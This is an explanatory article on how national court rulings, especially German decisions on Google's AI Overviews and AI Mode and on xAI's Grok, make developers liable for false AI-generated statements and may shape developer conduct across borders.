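# National court rulings on AI outputs as a form of AI governance

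## How a court ruling can act as a rule for AI developers

Court rulings on AI outputs decide who is legally responsible for the text, images and other content that AI systems produce. Judges in Germany, the United States, Canada, China, Italy and the Netherlands have begun to issue such rulings, mostly by applying defamation, data protection, unfair competition and negligence law that predates the technology. Each ruling settles one dispute in one country, but the companies involved often sell a single product worldwide.

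Suppose a customer searches for a furniture dealer in Leipzig, and an AI system answers that the firm takes deposits and never delivers. The answer is false because the system has confused two firms with similar names. The dealer complains to the developer (the company that builds and offers the AI system), gets a form reply, and sues in Germany. A German court orders the developer to stop making the statement. The developer can now suppress that one claim about the dealer, switch off AI answers about businesses for users in Germany only (geoblocking), or change how the system handles accusations against businesses everywhere. It might choose the last option because people in other countries use the same system, and the next claimant may live in one of them. Munich Regional Court I decided a dispute much like this one, against Google, in *Final Judgment* (2026).

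### What governance by court ruling means

A court ruling in a single dispute acts as a rule for AI developers when it leads them to change their conduct in ways the court did not order. A developer's compliance with an order against it therefore does not count. A ruling has this wider effect when a competitor reads the judgment and changes its own system, or when the losing developer goes further than the order requires by making the same change for other claimants or in other countries.

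The idea that court rulings can act as rules is much older than AI. The American appeals judge Posner (2009), in *Regulation (Agencies) Versus Litigation (Courts)*, described how economists of law treat liability for wrongs such as negligence and defamation as "regulation by judges". On that view, lawsuits serve mainly to deter future wrongdoing and only secondarily to compensate victims. *The Radiating Effects of Courts* (1983) argues that the influence of courts on the wider world depends on their audiences' resources and existing norms as well as on the judgments themselves. A start-up with no lawyers may not hear of a German judgment, or may draw quite different lessons from it than a developer with lawyers on three continents.

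Court rulings can influence AI developers through legal advice. In Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), the lawyers T. Markus Funk and Hope Anderson advised companies to test their models before release for false statements about people and organisations, correct errors quickly after a complaint, and keep logs of prompts and outputs. They added that business customers demand indemnities, which are promises to cover the cost of legal claims. A judgment may therefore affect a company through its lawyer, insurer or customers even if nobody sues it. However, Funk and Anderson also reported that most American suits over false chatbot statements had ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, often before any substantive ruling, so their advice rested at least partly on rulings they expected.

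Researchers disagree about how much courts govern AI. Assunção (2025), in *Beyond Regulation*, collected 500 cases from 39 countries and jurisdictions, including decisions by administrative bodies, and concluded that "courts are already regulating AI". Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, examined 559 opinions of US federal courts and found that judges relied on existing legal doctrines. They call the result "piecemeal" governance, because courts hear only claims about harms that fit an old statute. Both counts should be read with caution because many of the cases are about legal work. In 217 of the 559 opinions, AI appeared only as a tool in the legal process, typically because someone had submitted a document written with it, and only 44 of the rest concerned generative AI, which composes text or images. The largest group in Assunção's collection, 92 cases, also concerns the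 legal profession. More importantly, neither count shows whether any developer did anything differently after a ruling.

Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, thinks courts are too slow to rein in AI developers. His main example is the copyright suit that the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, which by May 2026 had more than 1,300 docket entries and was still far from resolved in the trial court. Meanwhile the industry grew so large that a judge would now hesitate to rule against its basic methods. This is a serious objection to relying on American copyright litigation, but it applies less to a request for a quick order to stop one statement. The Munich judges ruled less than four months after the claimants' first letter to Google.

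### The steps of a case

The Leipzig dealer must first find a court with jurisdiction, meaning authority to hear the case. Even if the developer runs its European business from Dublin, the dealer need not sue in Ireland. Under the EU's Brussels I Regulation, a business may sue over an online attack on its reputation in the member state where its interests are centred. Munich Regional Court I accepted jurisdiction over claimants with their registered office in Munich.

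A court that has jurisdiction over a case may still have to apply foreign law. The EU has common rules for deciding which country's law applies to most kinds of harm outside contracts, but they exclude injuries to reputation and other personality rights, so each member state uses its own rule. Germany's rule lets the injured party ask for the law of the place where the harm took effect. An output that harms someone in several countries may therefore fall under several national laws, even without any disagreement between judges.

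The dealer then needs a legal ground for its claim. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the use of personal data, does not apply because it protects human beings and the dealer is a company. German law includes a corporate right of personality, which protects a firm's standing as a business. An American claimant would normally plead defamation, and would have to show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact to a third party, was at fault, and caused harm.

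Fault is hard to prove when software produces a false statement, because defamation law traditionally looks at what the speaker knew or should have known, and software has no state of mind. According to a Bloomberg Government article, American courts will probably consider instead whether the company was reckless in designing or releasing a model likely to produce falsehoods, or failed to correct them after being notified. In Germany, a claimant who only wants the statement to stop can win without proving fault.

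A ruling's effect on a developer depends heavily on whether the court awards damages or grants an injunction. Damages are money for harm already done. A rich developer can pay them and leave its product unchanged, though many awards, or the prospect of them, may change that decision. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, backed by penalties. In the Munich case, these were a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, or custody for members of the management. Because a generative system composes each answer afresh, there may be no stored page to delete, so the developer has to filter the answer or alter whatever produced it. An injunction typically names particular statements about a particular claimant. Its wording doesn't bind other companies, but they study the reasoning behind it.

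The losing party can usually appeal, so the first court's ruling may not last. Holland, of the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law, explains that German civil courts have three levels, with a federal court at the top. Google said it would appeal the Munich decision, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

### Interim rulings

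A claimant who cannot wait for a full trial may ask for an interim ruling, a quick and provisional decision. According to *Provisional Measures* (Heinze, 2012), the parties keep the right to a full trial, the court may have to rely on whatever evidence is readily available, and an applicant can owe compensation for damage caused by an order that later turns out to be unjustified. In Germany, the standard of proof is also lower, and judges accept affidavits, even from the claimant, according to the law firm Willkie. German judges order parties to refrain from something fairly often, but order them to take positive action only in extraordinary cases.

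The Munich decision rules on an application for a preliminary injunction, so *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) treats it as interim. The decision's English version is headed "Final Judgment", which can mislead readers.

An interim order can affect the developer it binds much as a final one would. Heinze observes that it is often worded just like the permanent injunction the claimant would get after a trial, and that the parties sometimes accept it as the end of the matter. The market may also have changed by the time a final decision arrives. For other companies trying to learn what the law is, an interim ruling is weaker guidance, though how much weaker depends on the point. Thin evidence casts more doubt on a finding that a certain firm never trapped its customers than on a legal conclusion about who counts as the speaker of an AI-written paragraph, although a higher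 court may disagree with that conclusion too.

### Why a German first-instance ruling binds only its parties

A precedent is an earlier ruling that later courts must follow (binding precedent) or may follow (persuasive precedent). The two main families of Western legal systems treat precedents differently.

In common-law countries, such as England and the United States, judges have made much of the law. *Precedent, Rule of* (Vogenauer, 2012) traces how English courts came to treat individual decisions as strictly binding, which they did not do until the nineteenth century. Lower courts must follow higher ones, but in 1966 the highest court announced that it would depart from its own earlier decisions where that seemed right. Only the part of a precedent's reasoning on which the result depended is binding, and a later judge can avoid it by "distinguishing" the new case, or showing that its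 facts differ enough. Decisions of lower courts and foreign courts may persuade a judge but are not binding.

Civil-law countries such as Germany, Italy and the Netherlands base their law on written codes and traditionally reserve lawmaking for the legislature. Under the Prussian code of 1794, judges even had to ignore earlier decisions. Today, according to Georgetown Law Library's *German Legal Research Guide*, the vast majority of German decisions bind only the parties, but judges often take earlier cases into account. Decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court are the exception and bind all lower courts. Chambers' *Litigation 2026* (2026) adds that the longer higher courts have ruled consistently on a point, the less likely a lower court is to depart from their rulings.

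A first-instance ruling on a new question lacks both the authority of a higher court and the support of a settled line of higher decisions. The Munich decision binds Google and the claimants, but a judge in Hamburg could decide the opposite. If another developer adjusts its product anyway, it does so because it expects other judges to find the reasoning convincing, or expects that being sued next would cost more than the adjustment.

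### Whose statement is it?

Nearly all disputes over false AI statements raise the question of whether the output is the company's own statement or other people's content that the company passes on.

If an AI output counts as the company's own content, the company is directly liable for it from the start, even without prior warning. If the content belongs to others, the company can claim the more limited intermediary liability, which usually arises only after someone has notified it of a violation. Search engines in Germany have long had this protection. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes the protected platform as a "passive conduit", which becomes liable if it learns of an obvious violation and fails to act. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 statute, shields online services from liability for information that others provide. Such rules exist because nobody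 can check every page on the web before linking to it.

AI outputs fit this division badly. An AI-written answer may summarize other people's web pages, but the developer's system picks the sources and writes the sentences, and sometimes it adds an accusation that no source contains. The Munich judges treated the answer as Google's own statement. American courts, as Bloomberg Government reports, distinguish between hosting what others wrote and contributing materially to its creation. The choice directly affects engineering, because a developer with direct liability has reason to check outputs before anybody sees them, while handling complaints well can be enough for one with intermediary liability.

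A related difficulty arises when one company develops an AI system and another deploys it. A deployer is a business that uses someone else's AI system in its own service, such as an airline with a chatbot on its website. The passenger deals with the airline and may not know who built the chatbot. The developer and deployer of a search engine's AI answers are often the same company, but those of an airline's chatbot may not be. If they are different, a judgment against the airline does not legally bind the developer, and any pressure on the developer has to come through its contract with the airline. The airline can demand an indemnity or better safeguards, or find another supplier. It can also take the chatbot off its site, but it usually cannot retrain the underlying model.

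### The claim and what would count as evidence

The claim to test is that rulings on AI outputs differ between countries, that developers change their behaviour because of them, and that these changes cross borders. All three parts matter. If the rulings agreed, a developer could satisfy every court with one design. If developers do no more than comply, the rulings govern only the parties to each case. If every change stays within the country that prompted it, each country is only enforcing its own law.

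Opposite answers to the same legal question would be better evidence of divergence between courts than different results. An American suit for damages can fail because the claimant did not prove fault, while a German application for an injunction succeeds on the same facts, and the two courts may still agree that the company was the speaker. The treatment of warnings to users may be an example of real divergence. *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* (Jamison and Chelle, 2026) recounts that a court in Georgia rejected a claim against OpenAI partly because of its disclaimers. The Munich judges, however, did not accept the argument that users know to check AI answers. If courts applying quite different laws required the same thing of developers, such as correcting errors promptly after a complaint, that would be evidence against divergence.

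Convincing evidence that a ruling changed a developer's behaviour would be a dated change to the exact feature the court objected to, along with a company statement or court filing that cites the ruling as the reason. A similar change by a developer that was not a party to the case would be even stronger evidence. Timing alone proves little, because developers update their systems constantly and companies also react to legal risk before any court has ruled. Wilf-Townsend suggests, for example, that uncertainty about liability may lead some companies to avoid AI tools in health care altogether. If a developer paid the damages, blocked one sentence and changed nothing else, that would count against the claim that rulings change developers' behaviour.

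In principle, it is easy to check whether a change crosses borders by putting the same query to the system from several countries before and after the ruling. The same new behaviour in places where no court had ordered it would suggest that the ruling had influenced the developer beyond where it applied. Geoblocking would count against this. However, some orders also apply abroad. The Munich judges refused to confine their injunction to Germany, citing the EU rules under which member states recognise each other's judgments, so a change in Austria might only be compliance with the order. A matching change in Canada would be stronger evidence, provided no Canadian court or regulator had asked for it. Developers have little reason to announce such changes, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that nothing changed.

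## Germany: Google's AI Overviews before the Munich court

On 28 May 2026 the 26th Civil Chamber of Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop repeating a list of accusations against two publishers in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The judges treated the summaries as Google's own statements, but they left open whether somebody has to complain before Google must check a summary (LG München I, 2026). A developer would need to know that before deciding what to build. Several law firms have read the ruling as making Google liable for such summaries from the moment they appear, which goes further than the official German text.

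### From the first search to the judgment

The claimants were a Munich publishing house with 12 brands and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. The parent company runs the online shop Verlagshaus24. On 20 January 2026, a search for the shop's name together with "Betrugsmasche" ("scam") produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to subscription traps, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers on what to do. Google's autocomplete suggested "Betrugsmasche" when users typed the shop's name.

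A search on 26 January produced a similar summary with new accusations, including that the shop billed customers for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that never took place. Both summaries cited a law firm's article that warned about a different company and did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and demanded a formal promise to stop, backed by a contractual penalty. Google replied by email the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

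By the time of the judgment, the same search terms produced new summaries with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to a revision by machine learning. The complaint may have prompted it, but the judgment cannot have, because Google had already presented the new summaries to the court as evidence.

Google argued in its pleadings, and at the hearing on 23 April, that it merely ran a search engine and showed other people's information. It said the complaints had not revealed an obvious violation, because it could not know whether the publishers had dealings with the other companies. It also presented critical customer reviews of the publishers and argued that no urgent order was needed because the text was already gone.

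### Direct and indirect interference

German law gives people whose rights are being infringed a claim against the "interferer" (*Störer*). A direct interferer causes the harm by their own conduct. An indirect interferer willingly contributes to it in some other way, for example by supporting someone else's conduct, and has the legal means to prevent it. If a forum user posts a lie about a dentist, the user is the direct interferer and the forum's operator is at most an indirect one. This is roughly the distinction between direct and intermediary liability.

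In search engine cases, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, asks whether the operator only makes other people's content findable or adopts it as its own. An operator adopts content if a reasonable average user would think the operator takes responsibility for it, and judges should be slow to find adoption. The Munich judges largely avoided this question by finding that the AI Overviews were not other people's content.

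The court pointed to the wording of the summaries, which began by affirming the user's suspicion and then arranged the material under headings that none of the linked pages contained. It held Google responsible for the output because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and was the only one able to influence the algorithms.

The judges put most weight on statements that appeared in none of the sources. No linked page connected the publishers with the other company or claimed that they kept switching names. The judges reasoned that the law firm's article, which had nothing to do with the publishers, would hardly have appeared as the leading source if Google had only been displaying search results.

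Besides such inventions, the order covers accusations that may have had some basis in online reviews, such as the claim that the publishers ignored written enquiries or failed to unlock digital content after payment. Google had put these complaints into its own words, and a few reviews by unknown users did not show that they were true. A summary can therefore be unlawful in Munich even if it roughly reflects what somebody wrote on the web. Google seems to think the ruling concerns only the inventions. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* quotes the company as saying that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and not about how AI Overviews work in general.

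### The Federal Court of Justice's rulings on search

Google relied on two decisions in which the Federal Court of Justice had been lenient towards it. In 2018 that court held that a search engine need not check whether pages are lawful before listing them. People cannot make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and a general duty to check would threaten their existence. The operator also usually has no contact with whoever wrote the pages, so it is badly placed to investigate disputes about their content. It only has to act after a specific notice of an obvious violation, meaning one clearly recognisable at first glance.

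The Munich judges thought AI Overviews were different on both counts. Google can compare a summary with the pages it draws on, if necessary through automated controls, without contacting anyone. People also don't need AI Overviews to navigate the internet, since they can already use ordinary links. Google's lawyers said at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but they offered nothing to support this.

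The argument about comparison is convincing for a mix-up like this one, where checking the law firm's article would have exposed the error. It is weaker where the summary accurately repeats a source that is wrong. Comparing the two would not reveal the error, and Google would be in the same position as the search engine of 2018, trying to find out who is right about events it knows nothing about.

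The Federal Court of Justice's 2013 ruling on autocomplete was more awkward for the publishers. The court treated search suggestions as Google's own content, for which Google is in principle responsible, because its software creates them from users' queries. But it also held that Google normally becomes liable only if it knows of a possible violation and fails to act.

The Munich judges said that an AI Overview goes well beyond autocomplete because it evaluates the search results and gives the user an answer, whereas autocomplete only helps to phrase a question. This difference explains why an AI Overview can do more damage, but not quite why Google should lose its right to a warning, since in both cases software composes text that no employee has seen.

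### Why the chance to check did not help Google

Google also argued that users can see from the links that a summary rests on other people's pages, and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that users might be able to verify a summary. But a speaker does not normally escape liability for a false statement just because the audience could have checked it.

The judges compared the AI Overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts have long recognised that many people read only the headline, so a publisher can be liable for a headline that makes a complete statement by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. An AI Overview is also complete by itself, and the judges found nothing in the two overviews at issue to suggest they might be unreliable. They added that if everyone did treat the summaries as unreliable and checked all the links, the feature would lose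 much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it.

A prominent warning might therefore change part of the analysis. According to *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, a commentary by the law firm TCI Law, AI Overviews now end with a note in small grey type that AI responses may include mistakes. The judgment does not make clear whether the note was already there in January. TCI Law doubts that this note is enough and recommends a conspicuous one at the top. Even a large notice would address only the point about missing signs of unreliability. The judges' broader principle, that the possibility of further research does not excuse a false statement, would still count against Google.

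### What the court left open about complaints

In paragraph 45, the judges wrote that one might consider requiring Google to check a statement only after somebody has pointed out that it may be unlawful. They did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained by email and through the online form, and Google still had not compared the summary with its sources.

The judges did reject the other half of the 2018 rule for search results, under which Google need only react to obvious violations. This may well have decided the case, because an outsider cannot tell at first glance whether a publisher has dealings with another company. Google would therefore have had a respectable defence under the 2018 rule, but the judges expected it to look at the sources.

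Their main reason was that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue. The websites had never made the accusations, so the publishers could not sue them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could leave a false statement online whenever it took some investigation to show that it was false. This is a strong argument against protecting AI summaries in the same way as links, but it does not show that Google should be liable before anyone complains. Requiring a thorough check after every specific complaint would solve most of this problem, though people would be unprotected until they discovered the statement.

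The judges nevertheless classed Google as a direct interferer and denied it notice-and-takedown, the usual form of intermediary liability. This is hard to reconcile with their reservation in paragraph 45, but commentators have mostly followed the classification. The editors' headnotes in a later version of LG München I omit the reservation. The law firm SKW Schwarz writes that a provider in this position is in principle liable "as if it had authored the content itself". TCI Law asks how Google is supposed to prevent false statements that nobody has reported.

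Under the narrower reading, Google needs staff or software to respond to specific complaints by checking the summary against its sources and correcting errors, even those that are not obvious. Under the wider reading, Google must do something similar for every potentially harmful answer before a user sees it, which is a much larger engineering task. The facts support only the narrower reading, because Google had received a warning and the accusations continued. An appeal court could adopt either reading.

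### Opinions written by a machine

German law distinguishes between facts and opinions. People must generally put up with true factual claims about them, but not with untrue ones. For opinions, the court weighs the speaker's freedom of expression against the reputation of the person concerned. The judges classed most of the accusations as factual because evidence could confirm or refute them. They treated the remarks about dubious business practices and subscription traps as opinions, which the law normally protects generously.

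Google could in principle rely on the free-speech guarantee in the German constitution, even as a foreign company. But the judges gave that guarantee little weight because an algorithm had generated the opinion, so it did not express any person's conviction. They also saw AI-assisted search as mainly a business activity, and at most secondarily as a contribution to public debate.

Treating the same sentence as Google's own statement for liability, but not as Google's conviction for free speech, creates some tension. The distinction can be defended because Google controls the system and can fairly be held responsible for it, while the special protection of opinions exists for the sake of people who have them. Still, the argument could apply to almost any critical remark an AI system composes, including a fair one about a bad restaurant.

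The outcome did not depend on it. The publishers had submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other companies, and Google had offered no real evidence against it. The opinion therefore rested on a false factual claim, and such opinions receive weaker protection even when a human expresses them. The Federal Court of Justice had held in March 2026 that a critical review may be lawful even if it gives no reasons. The Munich judges did not think this helped Google, because its summary had given reasons that were untrue.

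### Why EU law did not decide the case

The judges decided the case under the German civil code and constitution, after ruling out three EU laws. The GDPR did not apply because both claimants were companies. The parts of the AI Act already in force only allowed them to complain to a market surveillance authority, in addition to any other remedies they had. The judges referred to the act's definition of a "provider" when describing Google's role, but did not use it as the basis for the claim.

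The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, limits the liability of services that store other people's content. The judges held that this exemption did not cover Google's own statements. They also pointed out that the act expressly allows national courts to order a service to end a violation. The exemption alone would therefore not have ruled out an injunction, even if Google had qualified for it.

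This limits how far the reasoning applies outside Germany. A court in Vienna or Madrid would apply the same EU laws but would start from its own national law on reputation, which may not distinguish between direct and indirect interferers as German law does.

### The order and its limits

The order prohibits eight statements about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, in the form they took in the two AI Overviews. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. The publishers did not ask for damages. Google must pay 80% of the court costs and of the publishers' legal fees, and each publisher must pay 10% of the court costs and of Google's legal fees.

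The court issued the order even though Google had already stopped showing the disputed text. Google had not given the formal promise that the publishers demanded, and it could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the accusations again. The variability that makes AI answers difficult to document therefore counted against Google. A company that corrects an answer can still lose in court unless it also agrees to a penalty for any repeat.

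Each publisher lost on two points. The first was the claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt-collection company. The judges did not think this claim damaged the publishers' reputation enough for Google to have to prove it true, so the publishers had to show it was false, and their sworn statement did not mention it. The second was the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious manner. Neither summary contained this statement. At most, readers might have drawn that conclusion themselves, and the judges would not prohibit Google from prompting an opinion, because an implied statement is unlawful only if it is a factual claim that readers cannot help inferring.

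The judges refused to limit the order to Germany in a single sentence, paragraph 84. They relied on the Brussels I Regulation, which covers jurisdiction and the recognition of judgments between EU member states. The operative part of the ruling names no territory, so one could read it as applying everywhere, but the judges' reasoning extends only to the EU. They did not discuss users in the United States or Canada, or whether a German court should decide what people there may read.

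The reason is also rather weak for the EU, because an Austrian court's duty to recognise a German order does not settle whether the order covers what Google shows in Austria. The safest reading is that the judges declined to limit their order to Germany but did not expressly extend it worldwide. This uncertainty matters little in practice here, since Google could comply worldwide by suppressing the listed accusations against two German publishers. It would matter more if an order required changes to the system itself.

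### Does the ruling lead to silence about real scams?

The most serious objection to the judgment is that it could leave people without warnings they need. TCI Law observes that a developer could avoid nearly all legal risk by programming its AI to say nothing negative about any company or person. A user who asks whether a suspicious email is a phishing attempt would then get no useful answer. TCI Law broadly supports the ruling but calls an AI that leaves out every kind of problem completely useless.

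The judgment does not require such silence. True factual claims remain lawful even if they damage a business, and Google may still link to critical articles and reviews under the more lenient rules for search results. The replacement summaries in this case are also encouraging, because they still described the other company as dubious but told users not to mistake the publisher for it. They were probably more helpful to somebody worried about a scam than the January versions, which identified the wrong business.

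The burden of proof is a greater problem. If a factual claim seriously damages someone's reputation, German law requires the speaker to prove it. Google tried to do this with customer reviews and failed. A developer could probably defend a warning based on a criminal conviction or an official notice, but new scams are often first reported in anonymous complaints, before any authority has acted. A dishonest company could also submit a sworn statement and challenge Google to disprove it within weeks.

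Developers also have a legal incentive to leave out warnings. A company harmed by a false warning may sue, whereas a customer who loses money because a warning was missing will rarely think of suing the search engine. Some loss of useful warnings is therefore likely if developers take the judgment seriously, especially where the evidence is thin. The size of the loss would depend partly on how courts treat careful wording. A sentence such as "several reviewers complain that their orders never arrived" is easier to verify than "the firm is a scam", because a developer can check it against the reviews. The Munich judges did not have to consider an answer of that kind, because Google's summaries had begun with a plain "yes".

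### The appeal, and a second court

Google told journalists in June that it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal. Nieuws.nl's *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid* (2026), a wire report of 12 June, wrongly dated the judgment to that week; it was already two weeks old. Google had one month to appeal to the Higher Regional Court, and TCI Law could not establish whether it had done so. No appeal decision had become public by early December 2026. If there is an appeal, The Decoder expects Google to cite a Berlin ruling from early June that treated AI Overviews as another form of search result.

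German interim proceedings end at the Higher Regional Court, so this dispute or another would have to go through a full trial before the Federal Court of Justice could decide whether its 2013 and 2018 rulings extend to AI summaries.

Aachen Regional Court has followed the Munich judges, though it was not obliged to. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes the court's order of 24 September 2026 about Google's AI Mode, a separate part of the search engine in which an AI writes longer answers. A doctor who had been a professor and head physician at a university hospital learned on 28 August what came up in searches for his name together with the German word for suspension from work. The answer attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes, all of which concerned another former professor. The supposed conviction was for sexual coercion,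 and the newspaper articles linked as sources did not name the doctor (Schebitz, 2026, *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*).

The Aachen judges expressly adopted the Munich reasoning that an AI search produces new statements which its operator can check against the sources. They wrote that Google would have found the disputed statements to be false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. But the judges also relied on the doctor's two complaints to Google, so their ruling did not settle whether Google is liable before a complaint.

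Google's conduct in the Aachen case is some evidence that the Munich ruling had not changed how the company handled complaints. The doctor sent Google a detailed account of the error on 28 August, three months after the judgment, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also had no effect. One refused complaint about a different feature cannot show how Google treats complaints in general, and the company may have been waiting for the outcome of an appeal. But a developer that had accepted the Munich judges' view would have checked the answer against the newspaper articles, which did not name the doctor.

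## Germany: rulings from Hamburg, Frankfurt and Berlin

The Aachen court adopted the Munich court's reasoning, but three other German regional courts have dealt with AI-written text under different laws or on different facts. In September 2025, Hamburg Regional Court held the developer xAI responsible for a false post by its chatbot, applying the same reputation law that the Munich court later applied to Google. Frankfurt Regional Court rejected an application against Google under competition law the same month, and Berlin Regional Court II rejected one under trademark law on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. All three are interim, first-instance rulings.

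### Hamburg: a post from Grok's own account

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users from its own account on the social network X. On 6 August 2025 it gave a German user a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. Grok included Campact, an association that runs political campaigns, and stated that a high share of the association's money came from federal funds. It cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports. Campact gets its funding from private donations, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, and told the court that it received no state money, directly or indirectly.

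The judges issued their order, LG Hamburg (2025), on 23 September without a hearing, because the post was still online. They accepted jurisdiction over xAI because Grok had written the post in German, under another German-language post, for readers in Germany, and about a German association. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that the judges did not rely on people in Germany being able to use Grok. An English answer to a user in Texas might therefore fall outside a Hamburg court's jurisdiction, even if it mentioned a German firm.

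Campact relied on its right of personality, which protects an association's reputation much as it protects a company's. The claim about state money was damaging in its context, so xAI had to show it was true. xAI submitted nothing when the court gave it the chance to respond, and the judges treated the claim as false.

The judges reasoned that users of X would not discount a statement merely because it came from an AI, and would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. They held xAI directly liable because it operated the account and had "in any case" adopted the statements by presenting them there. This wording left open whether an AI's text is the operator's own from the start, as the Munich court later held, or becomes so through adoption. The judges did not make liability depend on an earlier complaint, although xAI must have known about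 the dispute by the time they ruled.

The order is weak guidance for other courts because nobody argued xAI's side and the court explained its reasoning on attribution in only a few sentences. The facts were also unusually favourable to Campact, since a company that runs a social network account can expect to be held responsible for its posts, whether a person or software writes them. The same reasoning applies less clearly to a chatbot's answer to one person in a private conversation.

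The court set the value in dispute at €10,000. In Germany this figure determines the court and lawyers' fees, and is not an award to Campact or a fine. A low value keeps the fees affordable for a small association, but they are trivial for xAI. Any significant pressure on xAI to comply comes from the penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach.

When heise online reported on the order, xAI could still challenge it and the main proceedings remained open. Hogan Lovells lists the current status as unknown. Heise online also asked Grok whether taxes fund Campact, and Grok correctly answered that they do not. When asked about the order, Grok confirmed it and wrote that it adjusts its responses to comply with the law. The correct answer is some evidence that xAI complied, but Grok's explanation adds little, because a chatbot can generate such a statement from news reports without any information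 about what its developer changed.

### Frankfurt: doctors whom the summary did not name

An AI system can also harm a business without mentioning it. In June 2025 a group of plastic surgeons found a Google AI Overview on penis enlargement that they believed described the operation wrongly. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*, the summary described surgeons cutting through the internal section of the penis and shifting it outwards, whereas they cut only the ligaments that hold it in place. The doctors feared that the description would deter patients, but it contained no accusation against any particular surgeon, so reputation law was of little use to them.

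The judges then considered section 19 of Germany's competition act, which forbids a company that dominates a market from unreasonably obstructing other businesses. They accepted that Google was dominant in search, as the Federal Cartel Office had already found. They also thought it sufficiently likely that AI Overviews reduced visits to other websites, because users have to scroll past the summary to reach the links. Google replied that the total number of clicks had stayed roughly the same, but the judges noted that Google had acknowledged shifts between individual pages in its own evidence.

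The judges still had to decide whether the obstruction was unreasonable. They considered it "entirely possible" that an objectively false statement in an AI Overview could meet this test, and they thought health information should be held to particularly strict standards of accuracy. But on 10 September 2025 they rejected the application because the summary, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false". The bullet points after the disputed sentence explained that surgeons loosen the ligaments, so an ordinary reader would understand how the operation works.

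Heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* gives a slightly different reason, that the statement was false but the context made the error too minor to justify an injunction. PPC Land's version is probably closer to the decision, since it quotes the judges. The difference would matter to the next claimant, because on heise online's reading even a proven error may not be enough for an injunction.

The Frankfurt approach is compatible with the Munich judges' comparison of an AI Overview to a newspaper's front page, because the Frankfurt correction was a few lines further down in the same summary, while in Munich Google wanted readers to find it by following links to other pages.

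The two reports also differ on whether the judges treated the summary as Google's own statement. PPC Land writes that they rejected Google's argument that it was showing only third-party information, and quotes their description of the summary as a self-generated "conglomerate". Heise online reports that they left the question open. Both may be partly right, because the judges clearly doubted Google's defence, including its claim that it could not stop its system from producing particular phrases, but did not need to decide the point once they had found the summary accurate enough. Their remarks on liability therefore carry less weight than a ruling against Google would. ADVANT Beiten's *AI Briefing February 2026* (2026) aptly described liability under the decision as "not per se excluded".

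The surgeons also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. The judges called this part of the case "disappointingly shallow". They held that an AI Overview is a search result, not a separate product, and noted that it did not steer patients towards doctors who worked with Google.

A business can bring a claim under competition law even if no AI system has accused it of anything, which it could not do under the law on reputation. But section 19 applies only to dominant companies, so a start-up whose chatbot gave the same description of the operation would face no risk under it. Neither PPC Land nor heise online mentions an appeal.

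### Berlin: perfume imitations

The Berlin case concerned "scent twins", cheap perfumes that imitate the smell of expensive ones. A company from a perfume and cosmetics group found that when users asked for scent twins of a particular branded perfume, Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode named imitations and listed suppliers with links to their websites. On some searches, advertisements for both the original and the imitations appeared above the AI Overview. Google refused to promise to stop, and the company applied for an injunction on 26 January 2026.

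Its main claim was that Google had infringed EU trademarks. A trademark owner can only act against someone who *uses* the mark, and the Court of Justice of the European Union interprets "use" narrowly. The defendant must actively use the sign and control that use directly or indirectly, since only someone who can end the use can obey a ban. The use must also be part of the defendant's own commercial communication. In 2010 the Court held that Google did not itself use trademarks when it sold them to advertisers as search keywords, although it earned money from the sales. In 2022 the Court held that the operator of an online shop may be using a trademark when other traders sell goods on its site, if customers could think the operator is the seller.

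In LG Berlin II (2026), the judges found that Google met neither requirement. They wrote that Google merely creates the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. They held that a reasonably attentive user recognises an AI Overview or an AI Mode answer as a new format for search results, does not expect Google to write its own content, and sees from the many links where the information comes from. Google therefore did not need to distance itself from the text. The judges also held that such a user would not suspect a connection between a search engine and the perfumes it lists. The advertisements made no difference, because under the 2010 ruling Google does not itself use a trademark when advertisers pay it to run ads that use one.

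The judges also found that Google did not steer the content of the answers. These depended on which published information matched the query, and the perfume company had not shown that Google preferred websites that advertised with it. This is the least convincing part of the judgment, because Google designed the system that finds and rewrites the pages, and so could control the answers without favouring advertisers. Google could presumably also stop its AI from naming a certain perfume. Heise online's report on the Hamburg order describes filters as a normal way for developers to comply with court rulings. The finding about commercial communication is much firmer and was enough by itself to defeat the trademark claim.

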